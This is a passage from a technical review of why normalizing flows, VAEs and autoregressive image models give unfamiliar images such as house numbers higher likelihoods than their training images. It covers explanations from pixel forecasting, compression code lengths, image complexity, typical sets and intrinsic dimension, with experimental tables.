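Neither mechanism can raise the density of every possible image, because a density must integrate to one. If structured images gain density, other images must lose it, and nearly all possible images look like random noise. Lu and colleagues showed that very faint noise can remove the advantage of simple images. Their Glow model, trained on CIFAR-10, gave SVHN images higher likelihoods than it gave CIFAR-10 test images. When they added noise that raised the pixel variance of the SVHN images only from 0.05023 to 0.05027, the likelihoods of those images fell below those of the CIFAR-10 images.

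That noise amounts to one or two grey levels. It can't be predicted from neighbouring pixels, so it worsens the forecasts most where they had been nearly exact, as in the smooth areas of a house number. The result fits the forecasting account well. It would be hard to explain if the flow's likelihoods depended on the objects in the images, since a person would hardly notice any change in them.

### What the training objective leaves open

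Kirichenko and colleagues prove that maximum likelihood does not require a model to assign low density to everything outside the training distribution. Let $p$ be a bounded density. For any finite set of unseen images and any level $c > 0$, there is another density $p'$ that equals $p$ on every training image and is at least $c$ on every image in the set. The two densities therefore have the same training likelihood.

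The proof moves probability from one place to another:

1. Draw a small ball around each training image. The probability inside the balls is at most $u$ times their volume, so shrinking them brings it down to some $P \le 1/2$.
2. Draw balls around the unseen images with a total volume of $1/(2c)$, without touching the first set.
3. Keep $p$ unchanged inside the first set of balls, spread the remaining probability $1 - P$ evenly over the second set, and make the density zero everywhere else.

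The density around the unseen images is then $2c(1-P)$, which is at least $c$. For $c = 1{,}000$, the second set of balls has a volume of 1/2,000 and holds at least half the probability, so its density is at least 1,000.

The constructed density is not a plausible model, because it gives zero density to nearly every new photograph of clothing. Testing it on held-out clothing would show this immediately. Kirichenko and colleagues also compare two more realistic distributions. One is spread evenly over all pictures of faces, including slightly noisy or brightened ones. The other is spread evenly over smooth pictures of any kind, which leaves out the noisy faces. If both regions have the same volume and contain all the training faces, the training likelihoods are equal. The likelihoods of clean new faces would also be equal.

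Which of the two distributions a network learns depends on its inductive biases, the tendencies built into its architecture and training procedure. Kirichenko and colleagues argue that the biases of coupling layers lead flows to learn the distribution over smooth pictures.

### A bias and not a lack of capacity

With ordinary training, low likelihood was a very poor sign that an image was unfamiliar. Kirichenko and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.108 with RealNVP and 0.133 with Glow for clothing against digits, and 0.060 and 0.055 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN. Perhaps these networks could not tell the datasets apart.

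Kirichenko and colleagues trained RealNVP to raise the likelihood of one dataset while lowering the likelihood of a second, specified dataset to a fixed floor. The flow clearly separated clothing from digits, CIFAR-10 from SVHN, and CIFAR-10 from CelebA. It therefore had the capacity to distinguish these datasets, but ordinary training had not made it do so.

The effect did not generalize to other datasets. A flow trained to give CelebA images low likelihoods still gave SVHN images likelihoods similar to those of CIFAR-10 images, and the same happened with CelebA and SVHN swapped. Training against one dataset seems to teach the flow how CIFAR-10 differs from that dataset, but little about what is typical of CIFAR-10.

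Changing the masks altered the bias without using a second dataset. Kirichenko and colleagues compared three RealNVPs of the same size, each with eight coupling layers and a different mask. With the checkerboard mask, digits had higher likelihoods than clothing, and SVHN had higher likelihoods than CelebA. The horizontal mask narrowed both gaps but did not close them. The cycle mask divides the image into quadrants and changes each one using only the quadrant before it, so information about a quadrant must pass through the other three before it can help predict that quadrant. With this mask, clothing had a higher average likelihood than digits, while CelebA remained slightly below SVHN.

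A bottleneck inside the coupling networks had a similar effect. Kirichenko and colleagues inserted a pair of layers that squeezed the network's internal signal into $l$ numbers and expanded it again. On Fashion-MNIST, flows with $l$ = 100, 50 and 10 all gave clothing higher likelihoods than digits, although the two distributions still overlapped considerably at $l$ = 100. As $l$ shrank, the likelihood of the digits fell while that of clothing stayed the same. On CelebA, bottlenecks of 150, 80 and 30 numbers also helped, but SVHN images still had slightly higher likelihoods than CelebA images.

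With a bottleneck of 10, the networks could no longer predict the hidden pixels of a digit, and in the middle layers their scales and shifts looked like clothing even when the input was a digit. Some VAEs with small codes that were trained on clothing also reconstructed digits as clothing. This failure spoils a VAE's reconstruction but not a flow's, so two flows can reconstruct digits equally well even if they learned very different things from clothing.

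In another experiment, Kirichenko and colleagues changed the data instead of the network. They passed each image through EfficientNet, a classifier trained on ImageNet, and trained RealNVP on the 1,792 features it produced. The table gives the AUROC for detecting unfamiliar images by low likelihood.

| Training dataset | Unseen dataset | RealNVP on pixels | RealNVP on classifier features |
|---|---|---|---|
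| CelebA | SVHN | 0.063 | 0.9999 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.677 | 0.9999 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.560 | 0.9999 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.060 | 0.733 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.984 | 0.9998 |

The EfficientNet features have more than half as many dimensions as the 3,072 pixel values, so Kirichenko and colleagues rule out high dimensionality alone as the cause of the failure on pixels. But much of the success on features is due to EfficientNet, which had already learned from labelled photographs which differences between objects matter. The experiment shows that a flow can model semantic features when given them, but not whether it could learn them from pixels.

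### What convolution contributes

The coupling networks in image flows are usually convolutional, so each output depends most directly on a small neighbourhood of pixels. In *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks* (2020), Schirrmeister, Zhou and colleagues replaced these networks in Glow with fully connected ones, which have no built-in preference for nearby pixels. They trained both versions of Glow on Fashion-MNIST and, separately, on MNIST.

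| | Convolutional Glow | Fully connected Glow |
|---|---|---|
| Bits per dimension on Fashion-MNIST | 2.9 | 4.8 |
| AUROC, clothing against digits | 0.15 | 0.81 |
| Correlation between the likelihoods of the clothing and digit models | 0.85 | −0.2 |

The fully connected Glow was much worse at modelling clothing. It would need 1.9 more bits per pixel, or about 1,500 more bits to store a 784-pixel picture. Yet it was far better at distinguishing digits from clothing. Its likelihoods also depended on the training data, whereas the two convolutional models ranked images in much the same order.

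The two models differ in more than the type of layer. To fit the fully connected model on one graphics card, Schirrmeister and colleagues cut the number of flow steps at each resolution from 32 to 8. They also left its channel-mixing matrices at their random starting values to keep training stable. Part of the 1.9 bits may come from these changes, but it is less obvious how they could produce the better detection. The bottlenecks of Kirichenko and colleagues also suggest that detection improves when a model is hindered from predicting pixels from their neighbours.

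### What flows trained on different images share

If convolutional flows mainly learn what neighbouring pixels have in common, the choice of training photographs should hardly matter. Schirrmeister and colleagues trained separate Glow models on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN, and a million pictures from 80 Million Tiny Images, a very broad collection of small photographs. The correlation between the likelihoods of every pair of models was above 0.96. The next table gives the bits per dimension for the model trained on Tiny Images and for models trained on each test dataset.

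| Test dataset | Glow trained on Tiny Images | Glow trained on the same dataset |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.41 | 3.40 |
| CIFAR-100 | 3.43 | 3.43 |
| SVHN | 2.34 | 2.07 |

A Glow trained on CIFAR-10 encodes CIFAR-10 images in only about 30 fewer bits each, out of more than 10,000, than a Glow trained on Tiny Images. Tiny Images includes the CIFAR pictures, but Schirrmeister and colleagues report that removing them made no substantial difference. The same comparison on SVHN gives a larger gap, about 830 bits per image, so Glow did learn something from house numbers that it had not learned from general photographs.

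They then tested how little of an image is needed to predict its likelihood. One Glow processed each image as sixteen separate patches of 8×8 pixels, so it could not relate one patch to another. Its likelihoods still had a correlation above 0.95 with those of ordinary Glows. An even cruder score, which used no neural network, took the difference between each pixel and the average of its 3×3 neighbourhood and added up how common these differences were. Its correlation was above 0.83.

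Another experiment separated texture from shape. A Fourier transform describes a picture as a sum of waves, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). Schirrmeister and colleagues combined the amplitudes of one picture with the phases of another. To a person, the mixture looks like the picture that supplied the phases. But its likelihood under Glow had a correlation above 0.8 with the likelihood of the picture that supplied the amplitudes, and below 0.05 with the likelihood of the picture that supplied the phases.

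Still, Glow learns some features specific to its dataset. It sets aside part of the code at each of three resolutions, and the contributions of these parts add up to the log-likelihood. At the coarsest resolution, the contributions from models trained on different datasets had a mean correlation of only 0.26, compared with 0.99 for the full likelihoods. The contributions from the two finer resolutions vary far more from image to image, so whatever the coarsest one captures about objects has little effect on how the full likelihoods vary.

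### Flows without coupling layers

Kirichenko and colleagues studied coupling layers and expected many of their conclusions to extend to other flows. Residual Flows are a test of this because they add the output of a constrained network to the whole image, so they have no masked half to predict. Kim and Yoon (2026) trained both a Residual Flow and Glow in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*. The table compares their AUROCs for detecting out-of-distribution images by low likelihood with the earlier ones.

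| Training and unseen datasets | Glow, Kirichenko and colleagues | Glow, Kim and Yoon | Residual Flow, Kim and Yoon |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 0.055 | 0.081 | 0.026 |
| Fashion-MNIST, MNIST | 0.133 | 0.736 | 0.880 |

On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the flow without coupling layers fails even worse than Glow. On clothing and digits, both of Kim and Yoon's flows mostly succeed. They enlarged the greyscale pictures to 32×32 pixels and copied the single channel three times. Their Glow for these pictures also had only five layers in each block. Any of these changes might explain the difference from the earlier Glow. The high likelihood of digits under clothing models is therefore a less reliable finding than the high likelihood of house numbers under CIFAR-10 models.

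Voleti, Oberman and colleagues (2021) found in *Multi-Resolution Continuous Normalizing Flows* that continuous-time flows, which have no coupling layers either, behave much like other flows on unfamiliar images.

Osada, Takahashi and Nishide (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood of Normalizing Flow and Image Complexity*, object that the architecture of flows cannot be the only cause, because PixelCNN fails in the same way. PixelCNN, which is not a flow in the usual sense, generates an image pixel by pixel, predicting each value from the previous ones. Osada and colleagues also tested five flows, including two residual designs and a version of Glow whose log-determinant is the same for every image. All five mapped simpler images to codes closer to zero.

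The objection is much weaker against an explanation based on forecasting than against one based on coupling layers. PixelCNN forecasts hidden pixels by design. In a flow with fixed scales, a better forecast still leaves a smaller remainder, so the gain in log-density comes from the code instead of the log-determinant. In the table for a hidden value of 100, moving the forecast from 90 to 98 at a fixed scale of 0.1 shrinks the output from 1 to 0.2 and raises the log-density. Residual Flows fit this explanation less well because they make no explicit forecast, but any model that assigns high density to typical photographs has to capture the similarity of neighbouring pixels in some way.

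Lu and colleagues tested how much the choice of training images matters in three kinds of model. They retrained each one on the 10% of CIFAR-10 images with the lowest likelihoods, which are busy and detailed, and then on only the lowest-likelihood image. The table gives the correlation between each model's ranking of the test images and the ranking by the same kind of model trained on all of CIFAR-10. Entries with two figures show two stages of training.

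| Model | Untrained | Trained on one picture | Trained on the busiest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glow | 0.48 | 0.89, 0.84 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| iGPT | 0.03 | 0.96, 0.94 | 0.80, 0.94 |
| PixelCNN++ | 0.02 | 0.13, 0.13 | 0.91, 0.98 |

A Glow trained on only one cluttered picture still gave simple pictures the highest likelihoods. One picture contains about a thousand pixels with neighbours, which may be enough for a model to learn that neighbouring pixels are alike. Similarly, shallow convolutional networks learned to copy their input after training on a single image of a 7. PixelCNN++, an improved PixelCNN, was the exception, and Lu and colleagues suspect that it overfitted the colours and texture of its one picture.

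The most informative result about architecture comes from iGPT, a transformer that predicts pixels in sequence and has no coupling layers or convolutions. Before training, its ranking of images was unrelated to its ranking after training, so the preference for simple images did not come from the architecture alone. Training on a single cluttered image was enough to produce this preference.

### Transformer-based flows

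TarFlow, the transformer-based flow that *Normalizing Flows are Capable Generative Models* (2024) introduced, improved on the best earlier likelihoods by a large margin. It stacks several transformer blocks, and *Image Generation Models* (2026) explains that the direction in which they process the patches of the image alternates from block to block. With the mean $\mu_i$ and scale $\sigma_i$ that it forecasts for patch $i$ from the earlier patches, each block computes

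$$z_i = \frac{x_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

This is the coupling layer's formula with $\mu_i$ in place of $-t$ and $1/\sigma_i$ in place of $e^{s}$. Maximum likelihood therefore rewards accurate forecasts in TarFlow for the same reason as in Glow, and the objective does not tie those forecasts to a particular kind of object.

The two mechanisms may carry over less directly. Many of a pixel's closest neighbours lie in its own patch, and a block cannot use them to predict the pixel. It has to rely on the nearest edges of earlier patches, or on information that previous blocks have stored elsewhere in the image, which would be a form of co-adaptation. A transformer can also use distant patches, which might help it learn the shapes of objects, but iGPT could also use distant parts of an image and still ranked simple images highest.

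Training on noisy images, which *Flowing Backwards* (2025) lists among TarFlow's techniques, could make more of a difference. Suppose the forecast errors are typically 1 grey level in a smooth picture and 5 in a detailed one. Without noise, the smooth picture's log-likelihood is higher by $\log 5$, or 1.6 nats, per pixel value. Noise with a standard deviation of 10 grey levels raises the errors to about 10.0 and 11.2, which shrinks the advantage to 0.1 nats. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the total advantage could still exceed 300 nats. There seems to be no published test of whether TarFlow, trained on CIFAR-10, gives SVHN images higher likelihoods than CIFAR-10 images.

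## Compression of unseen datasets, measured in bits

The likelihood a model assigns to an image determines the code length, the number of bits a lossless compressor based on that model would need to store the image. If a model trained on clothing has learned generic compression, the compressor should also need few bits for handwritten digits. Code length can therefore measure generic compression, unlike reconstruction error.

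### From likelihood to code length

Suppose a source produces only four pictures, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. The codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111 take 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits. Each length equals $-\log_2 p$, where $p$ is the picture's probability, and the average length is 1.75 bits per picture.

Arithmetic coding comes close to these ideal lengths for real images. It gives each image an interval between 0 and 1 whose width equals the image's probability, and stores a number from that interval. An improbable image has a narrow interval, so the stored number needs more digits. The message length is always within two bits of $-\log_2 p(x)$ (Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh, 2021, *On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling*).

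A VAE cannot compute $p(x)$ exactly, so it needs a different method, called bits-back coding. Townsend, Bird and colleagues (2019), in *HILLOC*, describe three steps for a sender who already has a message of compressed data:

1. Use some bits of that message as the random numbers for drawing a code $z$ from $q(z|x)$. This shortens the message by $-\log_2 q(z|x)$ bits.
2. Add the image, using the decoder's distribution given $z$. This costs $-\log_2 p(x|z)$ bits.
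3. Add the code itself, using the prior. This costs $-\log_2 p(z)$ bits.

The receiver reverses the steps and recovers the bits from step 1. If the three amounts are 300, 1,900 and 350 bits, the image adds 1,950 bits to the message, of which 1,900 are for the pixels and 50 are for the code. On average, the net length equals the negative ELBO, so the pixels' share is the reconstruction term and the code's share is the KL penalty.

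Reconstruction error does not count the bits needed to store the code. A network that copies every pixel has no reconstruction error, but if its code stores each 8-bit pixel value unchanged, the code compresses nothing.

Code lengths also depend on how much variety a dataset contains. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, split the average code length of images from a distribution $Q$ under a model $P_\theta$ into two parts:

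$$\text{average length} = H(Q) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P_\theta)$$

The entropy $H(Q)$ is the shortest average length of any code. The second part is the extra length caused by using the wrong distribution. If the four pictures above were equally common, their entropy would be 2 bits, but the code designed for unequal probabilities would average 2.25. Nobody knows the entropy of a collection of photographs, but it is the same for every model, so it cancels when we subtract one model's average code length from another's on the same dataset.

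### Digits take fewer bits than clothing

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues measured code lengths for Glow models small enough to fit on one graphics card. They expected unfamiliar images to have lower likelihoods, and so to take more bits to encode. The table gives their results on test images in bits per dimension.

| Glow trained on | Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | Unfamiliar images, with a Glow trained on them |
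|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST) | 1.262 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN) | 2.057 |

In both cases the unfamiliar images needed over one bit less per pixel value than the familiar ones. Histograms showed that likelihoods were higher across the whole unfamiliar dataset, not just for a few outliers. A Glow trained on CelebA also gave SVHN higher likelihoods than faces, and one trained on ImageNet gave SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 higher likelihoods than ImageNet. VAEs and PixelCNN showed the same effect on the two main dataset pairs. The effect was present throughout training, so stopping early would not have prevented it. However, a Glow trained on SVHN did not give CIFAR-10 higher likelihoods than SVHN.

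The last column allows a test of generic compression. An average digit takes 1,437 bits with the clothing model and 989 with the digit model, compared with 6,272 for the raw pixels. The clothing model thus achieves about 92% of the digit model's saving. The corresponding figure for the CIFAR-10 model on SVHN is about 94%. Most of what each model learned about compressing images also works on the other dataset, but the waste is still considerable, since the clothing model uses 45% more bits per digit than the digit model.

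Xiao and colleagues compared three kinds of model and added two kinds of artificial image. Their results are also in bits per dimension.

| Trained on | Test images | VAE | Glow | PixelCNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | 3.20 | 3.25 | 2.68 |
| | MNIST | 2.18 | 2.10 | 1.51 |
| | Constant | 4.21 | 1.35 | 4.01 |
| | Noise | 8.89 | 8.96 | 7.71 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 4.12 | 4.05 | 3.57 |
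| | SVHN | 3.63 | 2.65 | 2.39 |
| | Constant | 2.49 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| | Noise | 5.98 | 9.38 | 10.17 |

At Glow's rates, a 784-pixel image takes about 2,550 bits if it shows clothing and 1,650 if it shows a digit. Xiao and colleagues enlarged the images to 32×32 before encoding them, which raises the totals to about 3,330 and 2,150 bits.

Glow trained on CIFAR-10 would need about 28,800 bits for a noise image, over 4,000 more than the raw pixels take, because a code can shorten smooth images only by lengthening others. No code can average less than 8 bits per value on noise that uses all 256 intensities equally often. The VAE's figure of 5.98 bits per value therefore suggests that these images were less random than such noise.

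The VAE and PixelCNN trained on clothing needed more bits for constant images, which are a single colour throughout, than for clothing, so simple images do not always get short codes. Perhaps these models need many bits for brightness levels that rarely fill a whole clothing picture. Their code lengths therefore depend partly on the training data, even for images without any detail.

The VAE's rates also differ less between CIFAR-10 and SVHN than Glow's do, by 0.49 bits per dimension compared with 1.40. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the VAE's bottleneck makes it ignore information that a flow has to model for every pixel. Although the VAE can reconstruct a house number accurately, it needs 11,150 bits per image to encode it, compared with 8,140 for Glow.

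### Compressors tested on unfamiliar images

Townsend and colleagues built a compressor, HiLLoC, from a VAE with 24 layers of latent variables and trained it on ImageNet images shrunk to 32×32 pixels. The network is fully convolutional, so it can process images of any size, and its latent code grows with the image. They tested HiLLoC on 32×32 and 64×64 ImageNet images, CIFAR-10 and full-size photographs.

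HiLLoC needed 3.56 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10, compared with 5.87 for PNG and 4.19 for FLIF, a stronger general-purpose format. On 2,000 full-size photographs, it needed 3.15, compared with 4.71 for PNG and 3.37 for FLIF. HiLLoC's figures are the sizes of actual compressed messages, and they are only 0.01 or 0.02 bits per dimension above the rates predicted from the ELBO.

HiLLoC uses a far larger code than the VAEs that reconstructed digits and house numbers from 100 numbers. For a 32×32 picture, its 24 layers hold 196,608 code numbers, 64 times the number of pixel values. It still compresses the picture because most of these numbers carry very little information beyond what the prior predicts. HiLLoC shows that a VAE can learn generic compression, but a VAE with a small code might have learned something else.

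HiLLoC used fewer bits per value on unfamiliar images than the 4.20 it used on test images of the kind it was trained on. Townsend and colleagues suggest that CIFAR-10 images are simpler, which fits the lower rates of PNG and FLIF on them. They suggest that larger photographs take fewer bits because a smaller share of their pixels is near the border, where the model has less context for its predictions.

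### How much the nearest pixels explain

Kirichenko and colleagues traced a flow's high likelihoods partly to prediction from neighbouring pixels. Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh tested how well such prediction works alone by building a model that uses only nearby pixels. Their local autoregressive model predicts each pixel from earlier pixels at most $h$ rows above it and $h$ columns to either side. With $h = 3$, it uses 24 pixels. Its random samples have plausible textures but show no recognisable objects.

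They compared it with a full PixelCNN, which can use all earlier pixels. The rates are in bits per dimension.

| Trained on | Test images | Full model | Local model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | 2.78 | 2.89 |
| | MNIST | 1.50 | 1.49 |
| | KMNIST | 2.48 | 2.44 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 3.12 | 3.25 |
| | SVHN | 2.13 | 2.13 |
| | CelebA | 3.33 | 3.35 |

Using distant pixels helped the full model mainly on the familiar datasets, where it reduced the compressed size by about 86 bits for a picture of clothing and 400 bits for a CIFAR-10 image. The reduction was only about 60 bits for a face from CelebA, and there was none for digits and house numbers. Even on familiar images, the local model alone achieved 97% to 98% of the full model's saving over raw pixels.

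Varying $h$ further separated the two kinds of learning. As $h$ rose from 1 to 5, the rate on clothing fell from 3.17 to 2.88, while the rate on digits fell from 1.54 to 1.48 at $h = 2$ and then rose to 1.51. Beyond a distance of two pixels, what the model learned about clothing slightly harmed its predictions for digits.

These figures are the most direct evidence that image models compress unseen datasets generically. But a small number of bits can still reflect important knowledge. Specifying one of Fashion-MNIST's ten categories takes only $\log_2 10$, or 3.3 bits, of the roughly 2,200 needed for the whole image. A model could have learned a great deal about the shapes of garments, and this might affect only the last few percent of its code length.

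Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh turned the local model into a lossless compressor called NeLLoC. The next table compares it with general-purpose formats and with HiLLoC on their test sets, in bits per dimension.

| Compressor | Trained on | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | ImageNet, 32×32 | ImageNet, full size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNG | – | 5.87 | 5.68 | 6.58 | 5.12 |
| FLIF | – | 4.19 | 2.93 | 4.52 | 3.51 |
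| HiLLoC | CIFAR-10 | 3.32 | 2.29 | 4.89 | 3.42 |
| HiLLoC | ImageNet, 32×32 | 3.56 | 2.35 | 4.20 | 3.25 |
| NeLLoC | CIFAR-10 | 3.25 | 2.13 | 4.02 | 3.24 |
| NeLLoC | ImageNet, 32×32 | 3.51 | 2.21 | 3.82 | 3.29 |

NeLLoC trained on CIFAR-10 compresses every dataset better than FLIF, although its network is only 2.75 megabytes, against 156 for HiLLoC. On SVHN, it uses only 0.07 bits per dimension more than the Glow model that Nalisnick and colleagues trained on SVHN. Glow is a different kind of model, so it is fairer to compare versions of NeLLoC trained on different datasets. Training NeLLoC on a dataset other than the one it compresses adds 8% to its code length on CIFAR-10 and 5% on small ImageNet pictures.

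HiLLoC is less consistent across unseen datasets. When trained on CIFAR-10, it compresses small ImageNet pictures worse than FLIF does. Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh attribute such poor results to the non-local features that a larger model learns from its training data.

In *Parallel Neural Local Lossless Compression*, Zhang, Townsend and colleagues (2022) applied the smallest NeLLoC network trained on CIFAR-10 to ImageNet pictures of different sizes. It used 3.39 bits per dimension at 32×32 pixels, 2.93 at 128×128 and 2.22 at 1024×1024. Missing context at the border cannot explain the drop from 128×128 to 1024×1024, because more than nine in ten pixels already have all their neighbours at 128×128. Larger photographs probably change less from one pixel to the next. Each average covers only ten images, or three at the largest size.

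### Image complexity as an explanation

Generic compression explains why unfamiliar images take few bits, but not why they take fewer than familiar ones. Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, attribute the difference to the complexity of the images. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes one of their experiments, in which they started from random noise, averaged neighbouring pixels in steps and enlarged the result to its original size. The likelihood rose as the image became simpler, although no step made it look more like the training data.

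Serrà and colleagues therefore subtract the size of the compressed image file, $L(x)$, from the model's own code length, both in bits per dimension:

$$S(x) = -\frac{\log_2 p(x)}{d} - L(x)$$

A high score means that the model does poorly compared with a general-purpose compressor. In the averages above, the Glow model of Nalisnick and colleagues beats FLIF by 0.73 bits on CIFAR-10, its training dataset, and by 0.54 bits on SVHN, so its advantage is larger on the data it was trained on, as expected. This result depends on the model, however. The Glow model of Xiao and colleagues beats FLIF by only 0.14 bits on CIFAR-10 but by 0.28 bits on SVHN, so its advantage is larger on the unseen dataset.

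Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem's formula gives this account a theoretical basis. If house numbers have much lower entropy than CIFAR-10 images, their average code can be shorter even though the CIFAR-10 model wastes more bits on them. The formula also explains the asymmetry between datasets, because when a model trained on simple images encodes complex ones, there is no lower entropy to offset the wasted bits.

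### Typical sets

A model can assign high likelihood to an image that it would almost never generate. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a Gaussian distribution over images, centred on a uniform grey. The grey image has the highest density, but the samples look like noise. With 3,072 pixel values, nearly all samples lie about $\sqrt{3072} \approx 55$ standard deviations from the centre, because there is far more space at that distance than near the middle. The grey image's log density is about 2,200 bits higher than a typical sample's.

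The typical set contains the images whose code length is close to the average for the distribution. On this account, images of house numbers have shorter codes than CIFAR-10 images and lie outside the typical set, like the grey image. The 2019 paper tests this by flagging a batch of images if its average code length is too far from the training average in either direction.

With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the typicality test flagged 42% of SVHN batches of two images and every batch of ten, while it flagged about 1% of familiar batches. The test failed when familiar and unfamiliar images had similar code lengths. A PixelCNN trained on clothing gave NotMNIST letters nearly the same likelihoods as clothing, and the test flagged only 1% of the letter batches even with 25 images in each. For the same reason, the test could not separate faces from CIFAR-10 images when it used a Glow trained on CelebA.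 Typicality can explain why a model does not generate certain high-likelihood images, but an image with a typical code length may still be unfamiliar.

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, also find the choice of the typical set arbitrary. They imagine a long string of digits, each with a 75% chance of being 1. If the string has 100 digits, the all-ones string lies outside the typical set, yet it is $3^{25}$, or almost a trillion, times as likely as any particular string with 75 ones. Replacing one typical string with the all-ones string would make the set more probable without changing its size.

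### Errors in the model

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath attribute the problem to error in the model. They consider it reasonable to assume that the true distribution of CIFAR-10 images would never produce a house number, even in infinitely many draws. A perfect model would then give house numbers zero probability, so any positive likelihood for them would be an error. The typical-set explanation instead requires house numbers to be possible but extremely rare CIFAR-10 images.

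A small error is enough. In their example, the true distribution spreads its probability evenly over a million images, so each has probability $10^{-6}$. A model assigns 1% of the total evenly to 10,000 foreign images. Each foreign image then also has probability $10^{-6}$, while each genuine one has only $0.99 \times 10^{-6}$. The foreign images are now more likely than the genuine ones, but the average code length of a genuine image has risen by only 0.0145 bits. With 100 foreign images, moving 0.01% of the probability would be enough.

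A rough calculation with the Glow models above shows how extreme this becomes with real images. The Glow trained on SVHN needs 6,319 bits per SVHN image, so there are effectively at most about $2^{6319}$ different house-number images. The Glow trained on CIFAR-10 needs 7,339 bits for each of these images, which corresponds to a probability of $2^{-7339}$. All house-number images together then have a probability of at most about $2^{-1020}$ under the CIFAR-10 model. The model would practically never generate one, even though each is far more likely under it than a typical CIFAR-10 image, which needs 10,641 bits.

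Removing such a tiny error would not noticeably shorten the code for any CIFAR-10 image, so training does little to remove it. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem accept part of this argument. If CIFAR-10 images and house numbers never overlap, a perfect model would need infinitely many bits for a house number, so finite code lengths suggest that poor fit is part of the cause. But poor fit alone does not explain why the error shortens the codes for house numbers and not for noise, which depends on what the model learned about neighbouring pixels.

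### Low intrinsic dimension

*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) uses geometry to explain how a region can have very high density but hold little probability. Probability is roughly density times volume, and a region has little volume if it is thin in enough directions. The local intrinsic dimension of an image is the number of directions in which it can vary without leaving the high-density region.

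One example is a three-dimensional distribution made of two Gaussian clouds. The familiar cloud has width $\sigma$ in two directions and a much smaller width $\varepsilon$ in the third. The unfamiliar cloud has width $\sigma$ in one direction and $\varepsilon$ in the other two, and holds a small share $\delta$ of the probability. The density is higher at the centre of the unfamiliar cloud than at the centre of the familiar one whenever $\varepsilon < \sigma\delta$. With $\sigma = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.0001$ and $\delta = 0.001$, it is about ten times as high, but only one sample in a thousand comes from the unfamiliar cloud.

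Kamkari and colleagues tested the idea by estimating the dimension from a trained flow, counting how many singular values of its Jacobian were above a threshold. A flow trained on clothing gave digits higher likelihoods than clothing, but also lower dimensions. The method accepted an image as familiar only if its likelihood and dimension were both high. The table gives the AUROC of three methods on the same flows.

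| Training and unseen datasets | Likelihood alone | Corrected for complexity | Likelihood and dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, MNIST | 0.073 | 0.939 | 0.951 |
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 0.063 | 0.835 | 0.936 |
| CIFAR-10, CelebA | 0.391 | 0.479 | 0.655 |
| SVHN, CIFAR-10 | 0.987 | 0.771 | 0.987 |

The results support a role for dimension, since adding it helps most where likelihood performs worst. The comparison somewhat favors the new method, because its AUROC uses the best pair of thresholds for each false-alarm rate. Faces also remain hard to detect with a model trained on CIFAR-10. The complexity correction does worse than likelihood alone when the model is trained on SVHN, which is evidence that file size is not a complete explanation.

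Kamkari and colleagues reject the view that poor fit causes the effect. They found that digits and house numbers had higher likelihoods even than images the model had generated itself. A model fits its own samples perfectly, so the effect does not require misfit. This finding does not rebut the narrower claim that a CIFAR-10 model should give house numbers no probability at all.

### What later work supports

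The dependence on complexity has held up best. *Generalization and Memorization in Rectified Flow* (2026) reports it in rectified flows, a newer kind of continuous-time model. Kim and Yoon tested it directly by adding Gaussian noise to SVHN images, which raises their entropy. For Glow models trained on CIFAR-10 and on CelebA, the AUROC rose from very low to almost 1 once the noise's standard deviation exceeded about 0.01.

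In another experiment, Kim and Yoon used a pretrained classifier to judge how similar each test image was to the training images. They gave the flow pure noise in place of the image, with stronger noise for less similar images. This detected out-of-distribution images about as well as adding the noise to the image did. All the information about image content came from the classifier, and the flow's likelihood reflected only the strength of the noise. Entropy alone can therefore determine the order of the likelihoods.

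Work from 2025 makes it harder to blame poor detection on insufficient training. *OOD Detection with immature Models* found that partly trained Glow models mostly detected unfamiliar images better than fully trained ones. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* modelled the features that a classifier extracts from ImageNet pictures, and found that detection improved steadily as the model's fit was deliberately made worse. Diffusion transformers, which generate far better images than Glow, can also fail badly at detection.

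Misestimation therefore remains an explanation only in its narrow form, in which the error involves negligible total probability and better training on the same images would not remove it. Typical sets and low dimension still describe how such an error can coexist with realistic samples. None of the four explanations has led to a remedy that researchers accept as final. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still treats the high likelihoods as a problem to solve and criticises earlier corrections for reducing everything the model computes about an image to one or a few numbers.

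## Autoencoders built to reconstruct any image

A VAE must both compress images and generate new ones. Latent diffusion, the method behind image generators such as Stable Diffusion, uses separate networks for these tasks. An autoencoder compresses images into codes, and a second network learns the distribution of the codes. Developers want the autoencoder to reconstruct unfamiliar images, so its success on them is unsurprising.

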